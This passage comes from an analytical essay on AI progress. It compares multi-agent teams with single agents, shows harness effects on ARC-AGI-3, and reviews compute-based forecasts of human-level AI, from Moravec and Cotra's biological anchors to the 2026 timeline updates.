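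- **Hybrid** teams have an orchestrator and also let agents talk to each other.

Every setup had the same tools and instructions, and Kim and colleagues matched the total computing budget. The percentages for teams show the change relative to the single agent:

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
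| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average effect over all the teams and tasks was −0.3%, but the effect varied enormously. Agents can work on financial analysis in parallel, with one reading company filings while another follows the news. But crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

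Coordination between agents uses up the token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a hybrid team took 44.3. Each had a budget of about 4,800 tokens, so the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the team had roughly 110.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. I would treat this as a rough guide at best. Single agents did about equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but teams helped greatly with one and hardly at all with the other. The statistical effect behind the threshold also became uncertain when the researchers accounted for correlations between results on the same benchmark. They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, but this figure is an estimate of extra work, based on records of what the agents did. The share of tasks that failed rose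 from 53% to 63%.

Why should a team of capable models do worse than one of them? Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give an argument from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the notes it summarises. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its notes perfectly, and real models often lose track of details in long texts. In that case a good summary can help. The inequality also does not cover teams whose members bring in new information, as the financial agents did.

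Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens. At 100 tokens, debating agents led the single agent by 37.0% to 29.0%, but 100 tokens was too few for any useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0% and the debating agents 38.0%.

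*PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, found that teams of agents trailed a single agent's one attempt by an average of 0.032, about three percentage points, over 358 comparisons. Teams trailed methods that sample several answers by 0.051, and they trailed by 0.012 where researchers had controlled the thinking tokens or the number of rounds. One study supplied half of the 358 comparisons, and giving each study equal weight shrinks the first gap to 0.010. A separate experiment, *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), found a team only 0.015 ahead for the same number of model calls, a difference well within chance. The team only tied even when it used two to three times the computing.

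These results suggest that much of the reported benefit of teams came from using more computing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that teams make most sense when their parts differ, for example in their sensors, permissions or expertise that others can check. The comparisons provide little evidence about such teams, because most of the teams compared were copies of one model with different job titles.

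### Twenty steps at 95%

Errors accumulate over a long task whether a single model or a combination of specialised components performs it. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Voting can improve this. Suppose three agents attempt each step and the majority decides. With p = 0.95, the majority is right with probability

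p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.993,

and all 20 steps succeed 86% of the time. With five agents it is 98%. Checking can be cheaper. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the bad steps, never rejects a good one, and sends rejected steps back for another try. Then 0.95 / 0.96 = 99% of the accepted steps are right, and the task succeeds 81% of the time, with only about 4% more attempts plus the cost of the checks.

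The arithmetic for voting depends on the agents making different mistakes, but copies of one model often make the same ones. If all copies fail together on 2% of steps, voting cannot raise the success rate on a 20-step task above 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. A checker that shares the model's blind spots has the same limitation.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used voting on a much larger scale to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson's team gave each move to a fresh call of a small language model, threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system made every move correctly.

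If a model is right with probability p and its errors are independent, a lead of k votes picks the right answer over a single wrong one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

A model that errs on one move in 500 would almost certainly fail over a million moves. With k = 3, the error rate per move falls to about 8 in a billion, and the whole puzzle is solved about 99% of the time.

This is an impressive result about reliability, but people had already divided the task into single moves and given the model a strategy to follow, and a program of a few lines solves the same puzzle without error. In ordinary work, much of the difficulty lies in finding the steps and recognising a wrong one. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a similar mix of small steps and consensus for businesses, where this difficulty will matter more than it does in the Tower of Hanoi.

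*PACE* recommends that researchers comparing a single agent with a team give any checker to both. Otherwise, they may attribute the checker's effect to teamwork.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent example of surrounding software making a difference is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

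In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and to condense long histories so that the model can keep working from them.

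The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the settings match. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort, and 35.2% and 96.7% with effort set to "none". The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. For games that both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had reported the same problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long history. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra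 support it.

The model still mattered a great deal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Sol later scored 7.8% with the standard harness. Many reports compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this credits the new model with the effect of the new harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

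The harness may be able to make an even bigger difference. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, claim that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with their harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's runs.

This is good evidence that a model's score can badly understate what a system built around it can do. It is much weaker evidence that joining specialised components produces general capability. The adapter contains no skill at games. It mainly lets the model retain its own reasoning, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Memory is an important component, but restoring it to a general model is very different from assembling a general system from spreadsheets and chess programs.

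A third setup, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code, and here it did produce specialised components. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third to predict the patrols and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Each program was as narrow as Deep Blue. But Astra, a general model, wrote them after seeing the problem, so they resulted from its generality and can't explain it.

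### What would test narrow parts alone

Hearsay-II and Watson combined narrow components, and the resulting systems were narrow too. In today's broad systems, a general language model chooses the tools and often does most of the other work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) names large collectives of agents as one route from human-level AI to something beyond it, but that route also begins with general agents. So nobody has yet tested the claim that narrow components are enough, or answered in practice the objection that the router must already be general.

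Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in teams doing web research. Centralised teams did better with a weak orchestrator and strong workers than with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the team with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 when every member was strong. The orchestrator may therefore need less ability than the workers, as Drexler's chemical-plant manager suggests. But the weak orchestrator was Claude Sonnet 3.7, itself a general language model, and the all-strong teams did better in the other two model families.

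A proper test would keep a few hundred narrow components fixed and change only the router. It would compare hand-written rules, a small network trained only on records of which components had solved which tasks, and a general language model. Researchers would give all three routers the same computing budget and the same randomly drawn tasks, including kinds that did not exist when the components were built. They would also run each router without the components, because a router trained on enough tasks might itself become a general program.

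If the small network handled new kinds of task nearly as well as the language model, but could do little without its components, the joined-components position would have its first direct evidence. If success on new tasks fell sharply whenever the router was narrow, however many components it had, the breadth of today's systems would have to come mostly from the general model that does the routing.

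## How forecasts based on computing power have fared

To predict from computing power when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing it will take and when people will be able to afford that much. The second estimate is easier because the price of computing has fallen fairly steadily for decades. The forecaster also has to assume that someone will have the right program ready by then, which can't be predicted from hardware prices.

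### From the retina to the home computer

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do similar work:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. That makes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
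3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step assumes that efficient programs exist for everything else the brain does, as they do for finding edges. Moravec allowed only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

Hans Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's chips were equivalent to 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov used. A modern chess program would play at his level on a 1994 PC, which manages at most about 100 MIPS. By the same reasoning, Kasparov was using a millionth of his brainpower. Because a better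 program changes the answer 30,000-fold, the check is weak evidence about the brain's computing power.

Moravec estimated the date by extending the trend in prices. AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so they needed 200,000 times more, or 17.6 doublings. That would take until 2016 if the available computing power doubled every year, until 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and until 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec expected the hardware to be in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030.

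This part of the forecast has done well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, which was Moravec's target price. It can do roughly 10¹⁴ floating-point operations a second. These are not quite the instructions he was counting, and the card reaches that speed only on highly parallel work, but the result is close for a forecast made 27 years earlier. His memory forecast was less accurate. He thought matching a brain would take 100 million megabytes, and the card has about 1/3,000 of that.

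Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities. He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of those abilities. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048. Computing power alone does not produce general capability, so the prediction depends on software improving too. Moravec argued that it would, because programs for reading text and recognising speech had improved as researchers got faster computers. So far the order looks roughly right, since AI models now prove theorems while robots still handle objects poorly.

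### Running a mind and producing one

In an earlier forecast, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a supercomputer that fast, and with it human-level AI, by about 2010. Yudkowsky (2021) discusses this forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as an imaginary debate. He dates the supercomputer to 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator had passed that speed in 2002. On either date, the hardware arrived earlier than Moravec expected, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

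One possible reason is that Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind but not the power needed to produce one. Language models show how much the two can differ. GPT-3 needs about two operations per weight for each token, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ in all. A machine that does 10 trillion operations a second, with enough memory, could therefore run it at nearly 30 tokens a second, faster than anyone speaks. Training GPT-3 on the same machine would take about 1,000 years.

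By 1998 he expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, to train a program once and copy it into many robots. AI companies now work more or less this way, but his estimate of a thousand was far too low. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over 100 days, needs nearly 600,000 times the power of his home computer.

### Kurzweil's dates and Searle's objection

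The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Yudkowsky reports that Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2023 and to have ten billion times its power in 2049. The RTX 5090 falls short of the first target by a factor of about 200 in ordinary arithmetic. That is under eight doublings, or about 11 years at one doubling every 18 months. When growth is exponential, even large errors in estimating the brain's computing power change the forecast date fairly little.

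Kurzweil did not think computing power was enough. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in 1999, notes that he also wanted "the complete set of unifying formulas that underlie intelligence". Kurzweil had almost no data on these formulas, though he had good data on the price of computing. He expected people to find the formulas within a few more decades because evolution had taken a few billion years and people had made a good start in a few thousand.

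Searle accepted, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil said about the growth of computing power and what computers would be able to do. But he denied that any of it would bring a machine closer to consciousness, or to intelligence in the human sense. In his view, a simulation of a brain does not think, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach does not digest pizza, and Deep Blue's symbols stood for chess pieces only because its programmers used them that way.

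If Searle is right, a computer could do all the work in an office without being intelligent in his sense. His objection therefore doesn't affect forecasts of capability, and no machine's performance could count against it. The strong form of the narrow-tool argument can be tested this way, because it implies that machines will not be able to do the work.

### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the compute needed to run "transformative AI" and to train it with the methods of 2020. Such an AI might raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

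Three of her comparisons assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than a human brain. Leaving out some detail, the training compute is

F × H × n,

where F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, H is the length of one training example in seconds, and n is the number of examples, which grows with the number of weights. H, the horizon, is how long the network has to act before it finds out how well it did. Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. Suppose n is 3 × 10¹³. If each example lasts 30 seconds, training takes about 10³¹ FLOP. If each lasts ten years, it takes about 10³⁸. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

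She gave each comparison a weight, according to how likely she thought it was to be right:

| Comparison | Training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | What a brain does in 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP, raised a thousandfold because AI learns less efficiently | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | About 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| The genome | A network with only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million | 10% |
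| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples that last hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | About 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | About 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | More than evolution | 10% |

The evolution figure covers the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

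She turned these amounts into dates by projecting three trends, which *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists as hardware prices, willingness to spend and the efficiency of algorithms. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Cotra's lowest comparison, with the compute of a human lifetime, already looks less plausible than it did. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times as much compute as a human lifetime, and did not transform the economy. If methods improved threefold a year after 2020, those runs were equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, a hundred times Cotra's adjusted figure.

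### How long until 10⁴¹?

The highest comparison shows how much depends on the trends. Going from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10⁴¹ FLOP means multiplying compute by 2 × 10¹⁴. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log g = 14.3 / log g.

If computing power grows 5-fold a year, it will take 14.3 / 0.70, or about 20 years, to grow by 14.3 orders of magnitude. If better methods also triple what each operation achieves every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the time falls to 14.3 / 1.18, or about 12 years. The lowest and highest estimates of yearly progress in methods from earlier in this report, roughly 1.6-fold and 60-fold, would give 16 years and 6 years respectively.

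Both trends have to hold for the whole period, and the first, 5-fold annual growth in physical compute, is unlikely to. Over 12 years, it multiplies compute by about 240 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls by a factor of only 64, so spending has to grow about 3.8 million-fold. A training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $380 trillion at the end, more than three times the world's annual output. Spending on a single run would pass a trillion dollars after about seven years. So if AI needs 10⁴¹ FLOP with 2020 methods, it will probably take much longer than 12 years, unless methods improve much faster.

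### The unknown method

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach of forecasting from computing power was mistaken. In his view, the date general AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. He argued that ignorance of any one of them is enough to make a predicted date unreliable.

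Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy very differently, and he expected the same to be true of computation. He also thought that estimates of the computation required would predictably be too high, because knowledge tends to accumulate and researchers look for methods that need less of it. He was suspicious of Cotra's median date as well, because it was about 30 years away, which is where AI forecasts always fall according to a half-serious rule known as Platt's law.

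The comparison between computing power and energy use goes too far, because AI systems' error on text falls predictably as training compute rises, while nobody has found that they become more capable by using more watts for the same computation. Platt's law, the observation that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about thirty years away, is also weak evidence. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, people who said "thirty years" around 2000 will have been right.

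A better reply is that Cotra's figures can serve as a rough upper limit. If one known route becomes affordable in a given year, people will have taken that route or a cheaper one by then, even if nobody can name the cheaper one in advance. Cotra counted a comparison as correct if any training run succeeded with about that much compute, whatever its design. But the limit holds only if the known route works. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style model, scaled up to the sizes in her forecast with the training methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have improved a great deal since, but partly through reasoning training, so they are not a clean test of his suspicion.

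### One wrong number

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, compares Cotra's Bio Anchors model with what happened. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she underestimated how fast methods would improve. She assumed about 1.3-fold a year, and the later estimate is 3-fold. Largely because of this, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold the model had predicted. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. A later version of the model, run with the new figures, gives a date of 2030.

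Cotra had taken her rate mainly from the AlexNet result, a 44-fold reduction in the computing power needed over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered it because she thought progress would be slower on a harder goal than classifying images. But easy targets make methods look less important, so she should have raised it. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on the others.

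Astral Codex Ten gives Yudkowsky partial credit. He was right that the date would be earlier than Cotra's, but he expected a new kind of AI to bring it forward, and so far ordinary deep learning has done so. I would give him a little more credit, because Cotra's error came from the growth of knowledge, one of the two things he said nobody could graph. The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast. It agrees with what many people in the field now expect, but that doesn't confirm it, because they are looking at the same trends.

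### What forecasters use now

Forecasters still use compute, but they now estimate the required amount from what AI systems can do, and few rely on comparisons with brains. The AI Futures Project, the group behind a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, has published several versions of such a model this year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used this measure as an input to forecast the arrival of the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought task lengths were doubling every 4 months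 instead of every 5.5. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, which is about 5 years at the slower rate and under 4 at the faster one. He also lowered the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, which brings the forecast forward by about six months at the faster rate.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. In August they added two inputs, revenue and coding uplift, and they prefer the second. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They extend the trend in uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. If uplift were 1.5 and the excess over 1 doubled every six months,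 uplift would reach 9 after two years.

The most recent change in forecasts followed a study by METR, whose researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. On 5 November METR reported that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

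Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gives two good reasons for caution: METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is clear only if Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He takes the report seriously, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%. The group's record also gives some reason to discount its dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July.

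In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam disputes the trend itself. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is the most relevant evidence against the early dates, because an automated researcher would have to do real research, but it covers only a few months.

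Expert panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. For experts, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

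### What each position tells a forecaster to do

Someone who accepts the narrow-tool argument should not change a forecast date just because hardware got cheaper, and should ask which program will use the hardware. This would have been good advice in 2002, when the Earth Simulator had the computing power Moravec thought human-level AI needed, but nobody had a program that could use it to reach that level.

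Proponents of the computing-power position recommend extending the trend in effective compute and putting most of the effort into estimating the growth rates. Cotra's comparisons span 17 orders of magnitude, but her forecast went wrong because of her estimate of the yearly improvement in methods.

On the joined-components view, forecasters should test whole systems, including their tools and harness, on real work, because a model's training compute may not account for a large part of what the system can do. Forecasters also shouldn't assume that a system will complete a long project just because its model does well on each part. Naam provides the kind of evidence that forecasters need on this view.

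Anyone who believed the strong conclusion in 1998 should have expected faster machines to bring better chess and translation programs, but no single program that could write software, translate letters and summarise reports. That expectation has failed. Anyone who expected general capability as soon as the hardware was fast enough was also wrong. GPT-3 came 18 years after the Earth Simulator, and in between people had to build much larger machines and find better methods, including the Transformer.

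The record does not yet show whether machines will be able to do most of what people can do, including unfamiliar tasks. The AI Futures Project's forecast will be easy to check at the end of 2027, unless companies or governments slow AI development before then.
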